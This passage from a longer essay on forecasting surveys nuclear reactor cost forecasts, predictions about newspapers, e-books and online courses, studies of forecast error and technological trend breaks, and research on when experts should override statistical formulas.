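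United Engineers & Constructors prepared the federal government's reactor cost estimates. In 1976 its cost manager warned New York's utility regulator that the figures assumed no rule changes after the end of 1975, and that "the regulatory climate is still dynamic". According to Komanoff, the firm's reports to the government contained no such explicit warning. In 1977 the Department of Energy estimated that a 1,000 MW reactor finished in 1986 would cost $1.1 billion, about half of what such plants actually cost after adjusting for inflation and interest.

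### Forecasts from finished plants

In 1974–75, a team from Harvard and MIT led by Irvin Bupp of Harvard Business School looked instead at what completed reactors had cost. They found that since the late 1960s, construction costs had risen two to three times as fast for reactors as for coal plants. Bupp later described the industry's record as "systematic confusion of expectation with fact".

William Mooz, at the research organisation RAND, followed with two statistical studies. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) reviews both. Mooz used the date of a reactor's construction permit as a stand-in for the standards it had to meet. In his 1978 study of 39 plants, each later permit year added about $158 per kilowatt in 1978 dollars. His 1979 study of 55 plants put the figure at about $140, so costs were still rising as newer plants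 came into service.

Komanoff went further and tried to model the driver. He fitted an equation to the costs of 46 reactors that came into service between 1972 and 1978, leaving out the turnkey plants. In simplified form it is

cost per kilowatt = constant × N^0.577 × E^(−0.105) × S^(−0.200) × site factors

N is the country's total nuclear capacity, E is the number of reactors the same engineering firm had worked on, and S is the size of the plant. The site factors include a cooling tower, which added 20% to the cost. Cost rose by 49% when the industry doubled in size, since 2^0.577 is about 1.49, and fell by 7% when the engineering firm's experience doubled. Firms were learning, but their savings were much smaller than the increase that came with the industry's growth.

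Komanoff used N because he thought a larger industry set off more of the social processes that lead to new standards. His count of regulatory guides showed that the number of new standards had grown steeply through the 1970s.

Komanoff analysed coal plants in the same way. Both kinds of plant paid similar wages and interest rates, so comparing them removed much of the effect of the general inflation that industry leaders blamed for their overruns. Coal plants also faced new air pollution rules, which the Department of Energy assumed would cost about as much as nuclear safety rules. But Komanoff found that reactors cost 1.05 times as much as coal plants in 1971 and 1.5 times as much in 1978, even when the coal plants had expensive equipment to remove sulphur dioxide. He forecast a ratio of 1.75 to 2.65 for plants finished in the mid- to late 1980s.

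| Forecaster | Date | Reactor cost ÷ coal plant cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis Perl, utility consultant | 1978 | 1.44 |
| Bechtel, reactor builder | Early 1979 | 1.21 |
| Bechtel, after Three Mile Island | 1980 | 1.25 |
| National Academy of Sciences committee | 1979 | 1.0–1.25 |
| Department of Energy | 1980 | No more than 1.5 |
| Komanoff | 1981 | 1.75–2.65 |
| Sargent & Lundy, engineering firm | 1982 | Under 1.5 |
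| Department of Energy | 1982 | 1.6–1.7 |
| Outcome for 1980s plants, by Komanoff's count | 1985 | 2.0–2.5 |

Extending the earlier trend, a much simpler method, would have given nearly the same answer. The ratio grew by about 5% a year between 1971 and 1978, and continued growth at that rate gives 2.1 for plants finished in 1985 and 2.4 for 1987. A forecaster with the right data could therefore have matched the outcome without knowing anything about safety rules. Knowing the mechanism gave Komanoff a reason to expect the trend to continue, which the data alone could not provide.

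### How utilities' estimates hid the trend

Perl worked for National Economic Research Associates, a consulting firm with many utility clients. He too found that reactor costs had risen quickly, but he argued that the rise might be the temporary growth phase of a cycle. As a fallback, he assumed that future reactors and coal plants would cost the same as recent ones, which gave the ratio of 1.44.

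Komanoff traces the disagreement to the data. In an April 1978 talk, Perl fitted three kinds of curve to two sets of reactors. One set contained only units in service by 1977, and all three curves rose steeply. The other set also included utilities' own estimates for units due by 1985. Those estimates pulled the curves down, so the future direction of costs looked uncertain. From late 1978 Perl used only the mixed set, and he never published the talk.

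Energy Information Administration figures show how strong the effect could be. Reactors begun in 1968–69 cost an average of $1,062 per kilowatt, excluding interest, in 1982 dollars. When reactors begun in 1974–75 were a quarter built, their owners expected them to cost $958. A chart joining those two numbers would show costs falling slightly, but the later group ended up costing $2,346.

Other industry evidence had a similar flaw. A trade group's surveys for 1977 and 1978 omitted 12 of the 14 most expensive reactors, whose owners had withheld their data. Forecasts that seemed to agree were also often based on one another. A 1977 Ford Foundation study relied on engineering estimates from industry and government, and the estimators then cited the study as confirmation of their figures. The study also cited figures that Komanoff published in 1976, before he collected his own data, and that he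 admits he derived from government estimates.

### How far others confirm Komanoff's account

Most of this history comes from Komanoff, who earned his living as a critic of utility forecasts. His claim that Perl chose his data to suit his clients is an inference about motive. According to Komanoff's website, Bupp wrote the foreword to Komanoff's 1981 book, so the two were not independent checks on each other's work.

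The outcome has better support. *Nuclear Economics 2000* (Williams, Delene and colleagues, 1987), written at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the Department of Energy's nuclear office, puts the construction cost of a typical 1,100 MW reactor at $2.71 billion in 1986 dollars, without interest, and that of a coal plant of the same size at $1.305 billion. The ratio is 2.1, towards the lower end of Komanoff's range for the outcome. The nuclear office had no motive to make reactors look expensive. A 1984 Oak Ridge paper, *Regional comparison of nuclear and fossil electric power generation costs*, also describes reactor construction costs as "nearly double" those of coal plants.

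The better-run projects were far cheaper. Williams and colleagues put the cost of these projects at $1.6 billion, or 1.2 times the cost of the coal plant, almost exactly as Bechtel had forecast. Bechtel had in effect predicted the cost of a good project and presented it as the cost of a typical one. The coal figure comes from a cost model by United Engineers, but coal plants were easier to estimate.

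The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported in *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984) that reactor costs had risen more than fivefold since 1971, and coal plant costs about threefold. These figures add little independent support, because the office relied largely on Komanoff's data.

The Energy Information Administration's study drew on unpublished utility reports, although Komanoff reviewed a draft. It confirmed that costs had risen steeply and that utilities kept underestimating them. But it estimated that costs rose 9% a year after inflation, compared with the 13% Komanoff had found, perhaps because the two studies covered different plants. It also found that projects a utility managed itself cost about 35% less than those run by outside contractors, whereas Komanoff had found higher costs at the six plants in his sample that utilities designed and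 built themselves.

The agency also could not separate the effect of rules from that of management. Its equations had the same problem as the learning-rate fit, because rules, industry size and time had all increased together. Komanoff's number was right, but his evidence for the mechanism was therefore weaker than his evidence for the trend. His range was also wide. He published it two years after the accident at Three Mile Island, when he could allow for the rules that followed, although he had circulated his statistical findings in mid-1978, before the accident. Bechtel and the Department of Energy could also allow for those rules after the accident, but they still forecast much lower ratios.

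Earlier critics had been too cautious. In December 1977 the magazine Rain warned that reactors due in the mid-1980s would cost three times as much to build, after inflation, as those of 1968–75. Komanoff later estimated that real costs had risen about sixfold since the early 1970s.

### Three predictions about newspapers

In his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*, Gates wrote that electronic networks would give individual buyers and sellers more efficient ways to find each other (the Elon/Pew Predictions Database preserves the passage). He said that once most customers in a market shopped electronically, newspapers' classified revenue would be threatened, which could put much of their advertising base in jeopardy. He also expected newspapers to be around for a long time.

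Gates gave no date, but he named a driver and roughly the level at which it would matter. That level was a fair guide. Newspapers' classified revenue was still near its peak in 2005, when fewer than a quarter of American internet users had tried an online classified site, and it had collapsed by the time about half had. The match is only approximate, because using such a site once is a weak measure of how people shop.

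The publisher of an alternative weekly in Sacramento made a bolder prediction in 1996. In News & Review's *Mainstream Newspapers, R.I.P*, he wrote that by 2006 the Sacramento Bee and most other local dailies would either have closed or be losing so much money that their owners would wish they had closed. He competed with the Bee for advertisers and admitted the conflict of interest, but he also showed his calculations.

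He estimated that the Bee made $28 million a year in profit. If it lost a fifth of its readers, he expected its advertising rates to fall by a fifth too, costing it $18 million. The paper ran about 225 pages of classifieds a week, each earning about $4,000 after printing costs. Losing 80% of them to the web would cost another $37 million a year. Together these would turn the profit into a $27 million loss, which he thought the paper could not make up.

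He estimated the damage well but expected it too soon. Between 2000 and 2009, American newspapers' weekday circulation fell by 18% and their classified revenue by about 70%. But in 2006 advertising revenue was still near its record, and about 1,440 dailies were publishing, down from about 1,520 ten years earlier. He had assumed that people would quickly switch to the web because it was better for listings. He had also assumed that the Bee's costs would stay fixed, but newspapers survived partly by laying off reporters. The Bee's owner, McClatchy, did file for bankruptcy, but not until 2020.

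Borrell Associates, a market research firm, is the most puzzling of the three because it understood the mechanism and still expected a recovery. In the mid-2000s its vice president, Colby Atwood, told MediaPost that the internet had crushed the profit margin in newspaper classifieds. The firm forecast that job advertisements would earn $10.6 billion online and $4.8 billion in newspapers in 2010. Newspapers' revenue from job advertisements had already fallen to about $0.9 billion in 2009, so even this gloomy forecast was about five times too high.

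In August 2009 the firm predicted that newspapers' print advertising would grow by 2.4% in 2010 and be 8.7% higher by 2014 (Corbin, 2009, *Internet be damned, newspapers to stop their slide?*). Atwood, by then its president, said that pessimists were "forecasting with a ruler". According to industry figures, print advertising instead fell by about a third, from roughly $25 billion in 2009 to $16 billion in 2014. Borrell started from a higher base of $35.9 billion, so percentages are a fairer comparison than dollar amounts.

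Atwood's objection to extending a trend with a ruler had some merit, since trends do bend and a recession was depressing advertising at the time. But he made the same mistake as Perl, who had treated the rise in reactor costs as temporary. Both expected a steep trend to turn while its cause was still operating. Regulators were still issuing new safety rules in 1978, and advertisers were still moving online in 2009.

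### E-books and online courses

At a conference in August 2010, Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of MIT's Media Lab, said the physical book would be dead in five years, meaning that digital books would be dominant. Sales growth supported his forecast. American e-book sales were more than doubling every year, and in May 2011 Amazon announced it was selling more Kindle books than printed ones. In 2013 the accounting firm PwC forecast that American e-book sales would overtake print in 2017, at around $8 billion.

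E-books levelled off at about a fifth of American publishers' revenue from general books, then fell to about an eighth. Publishers earned roughly $2 billion from them in 2017, a quarter of PwC's figure. That count misses many books that authors publish themselves through Amazon, but sales of those would have to be roughly $6 billion to close the gap. Sales of printed books rose from about 620 million copies in 2013 to more than 760 million in 2023, according to the retail tracker BookScan.

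Free online courses attracted similar predictions. In 2011 about 160,000 people signed up for a free course on artificial intelligence that Sebastian Thrun helped teach at Stanford. He then founded Udacity to offer more such courses, and told Wired in 2012 that in 50 years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education. Clayton Christensen, the theorist of disruptive innovation, said in 2013 that half of American universities might be bankrupt within 15 years.

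The number of degree-granting colleges in the United States fell by about a sixth, from about 4,700 in 2012 to about 3,900 a decade later. Most of the colleges lost were for-profit ones, which had come under pressure from tighter federal rules and falling enrolment. Universities in general did not lose their students to free courses. Thrun's deadline is 2062 and Christensen's is 2028, so neither forecast has failed yet, but Christensen's would need a collapse in the next two years to come true.

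### What the customer was paying for

These predictions for newspapers, books and universities all started from the fact that the internet makes another copy almost free. Whether they proved right depended on what the customers were buying.

An employer who bought a classified advertisement was paying only to reach people looking for work, and a website offered the same service for next to nothing. The employer lost nothing by switching, and the newspaper had no claim over the advertisement that could have prevented the switch.

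A reader who buys a novel wants that particular text, and copyright lets the publisher decide who may sell it. Cheap copying also removed only a small part of the cost. The New York Times estimated in 2010 that printing, storing and shipping a $26 hardback cost its publisher about $3.25. Authors, editors and booksellers still had to be paid for an e-book, so it could not be nearly free, as an online listing was. Even if e-books had overtaken print, most of the money would have gone to the same publishers. The change of format that Negroponte and PwC predicted would have hurt printers and bookshops far more than publishers.

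A student pays a university for a degree that employers recognise, and for teaching, deadlines and the company of other students. Lectures are a small part of this, and motivated people could already find the same material in books and recordings. Harvard and MIT recorded about 840,000 registrations in their first 17 free courses and issued about 43,000 certificates, or about one for every 20 registrations.

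In 2012, Colorado State University's online campus offered credit to anyone who passed a Udacity course and a supervised exam. The exam cost $89, while an ordinary course cost about $1,050. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that almost a year later nobody had taken up the offer. One course at one college is thin evidence, but it suggests that something other than price kept students in ordinary courses.

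Cheap copying is most dangerous to a seller when customers are paying for the thing being copied and the seller cannot stop others from supplying it. Recorded music met both conditions. Copyright protected the recordings, but a listener could turn a CD into a file in minutes and share it with strangers. American recorded music revenue fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in 2014. Copyright was not enough without practical control over copying, which book publishers had because few people would scan a whole novel.

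The rule fits all four industries, but anyone who writes it today already knows how they turned out. Some of the evidence was available in time, such as the cost of printing a hardback in 2010. Other explanations also fit. Readers may simply like paper, and American students can use federal grants and loans only at accredited institutions, which would protect universities even if a free course were an equal substitute.

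### The warnings side by side

| Prediction | Mechanism | Number or date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bupp's team, 1974–75 | Cost growth specific to reactors | Reactor costs rising 2–3 times as fast as coal plants' | Gap kept widening into the 1980s |
| Mooz, 1978–79 | Tightening standards | About $140–158 more per kilowatt for each later permit year | Costs kept rising for plants begun up to the mid-1970s |
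| Komanoff, 1981 | Rules multiplying as the industry grew | 1.75–2.65 times a coal plant | 2.0–2.5 by Komanoff's count, about 2.1 by Williams and colleagues' figures |
| Gates, 1995 | Buyers and sellers meeting online | Once most customers shop electronically | Classified revenue down about 70%, 2000–2009 |
| News & Review, 1996 | Classifieds moving to the web | Most big dailies closed or losing heavily by 2006 | Right mechanism, wrong date |
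| Borrell, mid-2000s | Job advertisements moving online | Newspapers' share worth $4.8 billion in 2010 | About $0.9 billion in 2009 |
| Borrell, 2009 | Print advertising recovering | Up 8.7% by 2014 | Down about a third |
| Negroponte, 2010 | E-books replacing print | Five years | Print still dominant |
| PwC, 2013 | E-books replacing print | E-books ahead in 2017, at about $8 billion | About $2 billion |
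| Christensen, 2013 | Online courses replacing universities | Half bankrupt by 2028 | About a sixth fewer colleges after ten years, mostly for-profit |

Every correct prediction in the table concerned money that a buyer was already spending and gave a reason the amount would change. The reactor analysts had measured the change in finished plants. Newspapers' classified revenue was still growing when Gates and the Sacramento publisher wrote, so they had no such data and reasoned from what an advertiser wanted.

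A warning could prove wrong even when its driver was growing fast. E-book sales and course registrations grew faster than the number of safety rules did, and both persuaded intelligent people. But they measured the popularity of the new product, not losses at the old one. Free registrations took no tuition from universities, and many e-book sales went to publishers that also sold the printed copy.

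The table has too few cases to show how often such warnings succeed. Bupp, Mooz and Komanoff were studying many of the same reactors, so their three successes count as little more than one. The newspaper predictions likewise count as little more than one. Counted by technology, the warnings of upheaval were right twice, for reactors and newspapers, and wrong twice, for books and universities. Like a list of famous failures, these four cases are not a random sample. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from 7% to 93%.

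## How often forecasts fail this way: counts across many forecasts and trends

Estimating how often a single mechanism overturns a forecast takes more cases than a handful of famous failures. Researchers have compared decades of expert forecasts with outcomes, scored lists of predicted inventions and measured sudden jumps in technological trends. They counted misses, errors in assumptions or jumps rather than forecasts overturned by one mechanism, so their counts put only loose limits on how often that happens.

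### Core assumptions and assumption drag

Ascher (1978), in *Forecasting*, examined fifty years of expert forecasts of American trends in population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He found that accuracy depended mainly on a forecast's core assumptions about the wider world, and much less on the method of calculation.

In 1970, one analyst might have extended the trend in electricity demand with a ruler while another built a model with hundreds of equations. If both assumed that oil would stay cheap, both would have forecast too much demand. In *The Forecasting Potential of Complex Models* (1981), Ascher called the accuracy of such models in economics and energy "undistinguished". A shared assumption can also make many forecasts wrong at once, as *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) shows for the 1970s forecasts of American energy use.

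Forecasters make this worse when they keep using an assumption after the data have contradicted it, a habit Ascher called assumption drag. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2013), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, give an example from Denmark. Road traffic there declined for the first time in decades after the oil crises of 1973 and 1979. Forecasters took the decline for a lasting trend and adjusted their models to match. Traffic boomed again in the 1980s, and the average error of Danish road forecasts rose from 3% to 55% within about ten years.

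The Danish forecasters treated the effect of the oil crises as permanent when it was fading. Perl made the opposite mistake, treating the rise in reactor costs as temporary while its cause was still operating. The Danish miss resembles an overturned forecast in that one assumption about traffic growth seems to have caused most of it. But the boom was a return to the pattern of the decades before 1973, so the forecasters had the right precedent and stopped using it.

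### Large errors without a new mechanism

Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied 210 transport projects in 14 countries that were finished between 1969 and 1998, choosing projects that had good data. They compared the traffic forecast when the decision to build was made with actual traffic in the first year of operation.

More than nine in ten of the 25 rail lines, a count that leaves out two unusual German projects, attracted fewer passengers than forecast, and the average shortfall was 51%. Half of the 183 road forecasts missed by more than 20%, but about as many were too low as too high. Neither kind of forecast improved over the 30 years.

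Few of these misses are likely to be overturned forecasts. The road errors look like ordinary uncertainty. The rail errors may well have one main cause. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that passenger forecasts run high because high forecasts help promoters get lines approved. But that cause was present throughout the period, so a forecaster could have allowed for it by checking how earlier rail forecasts had turned out. A collection of forecasts can therefore have a very high miss rate and still contain few cases where something new upset a sound precedent.

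### German growth forecasts

Economists have measured more directly how much of a forecast's error comes from its assumptions. In *How Forecast Accuracy Depends on Conditioning Assumptions*, Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019) gathered 1,390 forecasts of German economic growth by 12 institutions for the years 1992 to 2018, all for the current or following year. Only about 620 came with the published assumptions they needed about world trade, the oil price and the exchange rate.

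For each forecast, Engelke and colleagues squared the error in growth and the error in each of the three assumptions, then tested how closely these moved together. Errors in the assumptions accounted for about 75% of the variation in the squared growth errors. The typical growth error, measured as the square root of the average squared error, was 1.52 percentage points. The researchers estimated that it would have been 1.13 points if all three assumptions had been exactly right.

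The two results seem to conflict because they come from different calculations. Removing something responsible for 75% of the error should leave much less than 1.13 points, but the square of the typical error falls only 45%, from 2.31 to 1.28. The 75% measures how closely large growth errors match large assumption errors, in a calculation that includes no other factors. The 1.13 comes from a calculation that also accounts for the year and the institution. That calculation attributes much of the error in an exceptional year to the year itself, and its estimate of the effect of a given error in world trade is less than half as large.

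Both numbers combine three assumptions, so neither describes the effect of a single one. World trade seems to matter most. A typical error in the trade assumption, 4.5 points, was associated with about 0.8 points of additional error in growth. But this link was extraordinarily strong in the 2009 recession, and without that year the estimate drops to about a third. The estimate also loses statistical significance if forecasts from the same institution or year are not treated as independent.

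A world recession reduces both trade and German output, so a forecaster's trade assumption and growth forecast can both be wrong without the first error causing the second. Heinisch, Scaramella and Schult (2025), in *Assumption Errors and Forecast Accuracy*, tried to separate a shared cause from an effect of the trade error by using the average error of the other institutions to predict each institution's own assumption error. This raised the estimated effect of world trade, while the effect of the oil price remained ambiguous. The method is still less reliable when a shock like 2009 makes every institution's trade assumption wrong at once, although the trade effect remained when the researchers allowed for differences between years.

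Engelke and colleagues' findings support Ascher's view that assumptions matter a great deal, but they don't show that one mechanism overturned many of the forecasts. Recessions had happened before, the forecasts looked at most two years ahead, and most of the typical error would have remained even with perfect assumptions.

### Breaks in 38 technological trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group updated until 2020, looks at technology itself instead of forecasts. The group wanted to know how often progress leaps far ahead of its past trend, as a guide to whether AI might do so. It measured the size of each trend break in years:

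size of break = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the last value

If a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now 800, the gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the break from the trend is 95 years.

AI Impacts studied 38 trends and found that 20 had at least one break, meaning a jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. Fifteen had a break of a century or more. In many cases, though, the earlier trend was too irregular to extrapolate clearly, and only 20 of the 88 breaks were clear departures. Ten events caused all the clear breaks of a century or more. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) discusses what may have led to each.

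| Event | What jumped | Size (years) | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of building in stone on a colossal scale |
| The ship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| Transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 and 1,335 | Electrical signals replaced ships |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft at last had the range |
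| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | Over 100 | Valuable crossing, new theory of design |
| Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 | Built to frighten Parisians, at the expense of accuracy |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics and huge spending |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets at last had the range |
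| A copper-based ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Temperature of superconduction | 140 | New class of material |

The size of a break depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ship size had been growing at a steady rate. But warships, which stood in for ships in general, had been growing faster and faster, and a curve that fits this acceleration reduces the break to between 11 and 13 years. The size also depends on what is measured. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

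Some of the breaks were predictable from a different trend. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must reach thousands of miles an hour to cross the Atlantic. Grace points out that anyone who followed the rising speed of rockets could have forecast a jump in the speed of transatlantic weapons once rockets had the range. The jump could not have been predicted from the history of aircraft speeds over the ocean. Rocket speeds were on record, as were the reactor rules and chip voltages behind other breaks, but forecasters of transatlantic speeds did not usually check rocket data.

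AI Impacts looked for cases that seemed likely to contain a break, starting from famous inventions, so its count of 20 trends out of 38 is not a base rate. It describes the result as a loose upper bound. The chance of a break in any given period is also much lower than the share of trends that had one at some point. Each trend averaged about 0.001 clear breaks of a century or more per year, or about a 2% chance over twenty years. Some trends cover thousands of years with few measurements, which probably lowers this rate. By another count, 1.4% of new data points were breaks of this kind.

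A larger limitation for forecasting is that AI Impacts counted only progress that came early. It would have left out processor speeds that stalled and reactor costs that rose when planners expected them to fall. The study also has no component forecasts. It gives a rough idea of how often sudden leaps happen, but not of how often a mechanism slows a technology down or takes away its market.

### Scored technology forecasts

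Other researchers have marked the forecasts in a list of technology forecasts right or wrong. Kott and Perconti (2018) review three such lists in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*.

| Collection | Forecasts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues, 2013 | Technological events with a predicted year | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% at 11 years or more |
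| Albright, 2002 | Technologies for the year 2000, predicted in 1967 | About 80% in computing and communications, under about 50% elsewhere |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente, 2011 | 18 developments in mental health care, predicted in 1981 | 13 of 18 after 30 years |

These rates aren't comparable. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period, early or late. A forecast ten years ahead could be off by three years, and one twenty years ahead by six. Even with this wider allowance, the long-range forecasts did much worse. The mental health forecasts only said whether something would happen by 2011. Someone guessing by coin toss would get 13 or more of them right about one time in twenty.

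Kott and Perconti collected forecasts from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel, that described warfare around 2020. They dropped statements too vague to check, which left 81 forecasts. Ten senior US Army scientists scored these, usually as either true or false. They counted a forecast as true if any developed country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in use, even an experimental one. By this standard, the forecasts were quite accurate overall.

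The standard is reasonable for deciding what an army should research, but it is much easier to meet than one based on cost or sales. A 1960s prediction that supersonic airliners would exist by 1990 would count as correct because Concorde flew, even though the official estimate that airlines would buy about 500 American ones was wrong. Scores based on this standard can therefore miss a mechanism that ruins a market.

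Forecast accuracy varied most clearly by field of technology. Albright found that forecasts about computing and communications were right more often than those in other fields. Kott and Perconti also found a large difference between forecasts of technologies for gathering and processing information and forecasts of those meant to have physical effects. One likely reason is that chips improved steadily for decades, so computing forecasters had an unusually reliable trend to follow. Craig and colleagues blame the misses in energy forecasts on surprises that the models left out, above all the economy's ability to use energy more efficiently after the oil shocks. But we can't tell from a right-or-wrong score whether a forecast missed because of one such surprise, several smaller errors or a delay.

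### How wide the base rate remains

Every overturned forecast is a failed one, so the share of forecasts overturned can't be higher than the miss rate. Miss rates in the scored collections range from about 20%, for Albright's computing forecasts, to 86%, for Fye and colleagues' long-range ones. To estimate the share overturned, we also need the share of misses that come from a single new mechanism, which nobody has measured.

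Two of the five famous failures (nuclear capacity, newspapers, processors, supersonic airliners and natural gas) meet the definition, and the processor forecast nearly does. People tend to remember these cases as having one cause, so the share among ordinary misses is probably no higher than half. It could be far lower, at a guess one in ten, if most misses resemble the road traffic forecasts.

| Forecasts | Miss rate | Overturned, if 1 in 10 misses | Overturned, if half of misses |
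|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and communications, 33 years ahead | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| Dated events, up to 10 years ahead | 62% | 6% | 31% |
| Dated events, 11 years ahead or more | 86% | 9% | 43% |

The collections are therefore consistent with any rate from about 2% to about 40%. The middle row is perhaps the best starting point for a forecast with a date less than ten years away, but its fivefold range is too wide to help much in deciding whether to trust a forecast or override it.

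More forecasts of the same kind would not narrow the range much. One event can make hundreds of forecasts wrong at once, as the 1973 oil shock and the 2009 recession did, so a thousand forecasts may contain only a few independent surprises. A count of misses also leaves out errors that cancel each other out. This happened in the EIA's energy projections, where the thesis *Evaluation of errors in national energy forecasts* (2005) found price errors of up to 250%.

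Forecasters also cannot easily tell which methods are reliable. Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, notes that a model can reproduce the past and do well over short periods, yet still fail when the pattern changes. Agreement between models is only weak evidence that they are right, because their builders often share data and outlooks. Any list of possible surprises is also likely to be incomplete.

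A record of component forecasts and their outcomes would let researchers run the three tests on every forecast, not only the notorious ones. Engelke and colleagues ask forecasters to publish their assumptions for a similar reason. Even among professional institutions' forecasts of a single country's growth, more than half lacked the figures needed for the comparison.

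## Experiments on when to override a forecast because a case seems different

A forecaster who suspects a new mechanism is at work has to decide whether to override the usual forecast. Overriding it is an exception call, a judgement that the case differs too much from its precedents for the usual forecast to apply. Psychologists have studied exception calls since the 1950s, mostly in predictions about patients, prisoners and students, and business researchers have studied them in sales forecasts. In both fields, people tended to override too often. AI forecasting agents have sometimes made the opposite mistake and kept to a pattern after its cause had ended.

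### Meehl's broken leg

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on whether experts or formulas predict human behaviour better. The experts, whom he called clinicians, weigh the facts of a case in their heads. A formula combines recorded facts in a fixed way, such as adding up points for age and past behaviour.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, retell the book's best-known example. A sociologist's equation gives a certain professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The chance is now close to zero, so it would be absurd to stick to 84%. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but there are many kinds of rare fact, and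 together they may affect a good number of people.

In a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, Meehl returned to the example and explained why it justifies an override. His reasons, which Grove and Meehl repeat in shorter form, amount to four conditions.

1. The fact is objective. Anybody can see a hip cast.
2. Its effect is almost certain, and long experience confirms it.
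3. The effect does not depend on the particular question. A hip cast keeps a man away from football matches as well as the cinema.
4. The link between the fact and the effect does not rest on a theory that experts dispute.

Predictions about people rarely meet these conditions. A parole board may want to ignore a formula because a prisoner seems to have changed, but it can't be sure that he has or that the change will keep him out of trouble.

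### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed nearly 100 studies in which experts and formulas predicted the same outcomes. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in virtually all of them.

One of these studies, by Leli and Filskov, tested what happens when experts can see the formula's answer. The task was to diagnose progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests, and the formula got 83% of new cases right. Experienced clinicians working from the same tests got 58% right and inexperienced ones 63%. When they were also given the formula's results, the experienced group got 75% right and the inexperienced group 68%. Both groups would have done better by copying the formula every time. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula identify too many exceptions,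 so their overrides add more errors than they remove.

Grove and Meehl summarise a larger count, covering 136 studies. They count one method as better only if its advantage was about as large as the difference between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, formulas did better in 64 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all of the formula's information and more. Their training and experience made little difference, and the eight studies in which they did better had nothing obvious in common. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) cites a 2006 review of 48 predictions with a similar result, in which formulas did better in 52%, clinicians did better in 10%, and the two were comparable in the rest.

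Grove and Meehl use these counts to argue that overrides must usually be wrong. Where a clinician and a formula agree, they are right equally often, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would be more accurate than the formulas overall, but the studies show that they are not.

Grove and Meehl acknowledge that the argument proves less than it first seems to. In many disagreements with a formula, the clinician hasn't judged the case to be an exception, and may just be weighing the same facts badly or inconsistently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinician and a formula each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 30.

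| Source of disagreement | Cases | Clinician right | Formula right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear exception | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| The same facts, weighed differently | 25 | 8 | 17 |
| Total | 30 | 12 | 18 |

The formula wins by six cases. But somebody who followed the formula in all but the five clear exceptions would get 21 of the 30 right and beat both. Grove and Meehl think clinicians might improve on formulas this way if they set a high threshold for overriding them. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

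### Sales forecasts

Companies that make or sell goods routinely override forecasting formulas. Software forecasts each product's sales from its past sales, and planners then adjust the number for things the software doesn't account for, such as a coming promotion. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) compared more than 60,000 of these forecasts with actual sales at four companies.

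*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an earlier article on the same research, reports that the companies were a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products, a drug company and a national retailer, all based in Britain. On average, the planners changed 75% of the software's forecasts. At the first three companies, the changes reduced the average error, measured as the gap between forecast and actual sales as a percentage of sales, by 3.6 percentage points.

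| Adjustment | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Large | Usually helped |
| Small | Made little difference, and often did harm |
| Downward | Helped more often |
| Upward | Helped much less often, and more than a third went in the wrong direction |

If the planners at these three companies had made only their downward adjustments, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. Fildes and Goodwin blame the weaker results of upward adjustments on optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. They think large adjustments did better because making one takes nerve, so planners made them only when they had reliable information about a coming event. Many small adjustments seemed to be made to show that the planner was doing the job. Fildes and Goodwin drew these explanations from interviews and from watching meetings, and did not test them separately.

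At the retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. Its planners were often estimating how much stock would prevent shops from running out, which is more than they expected to sell, and this accounts for part of the apparent error.

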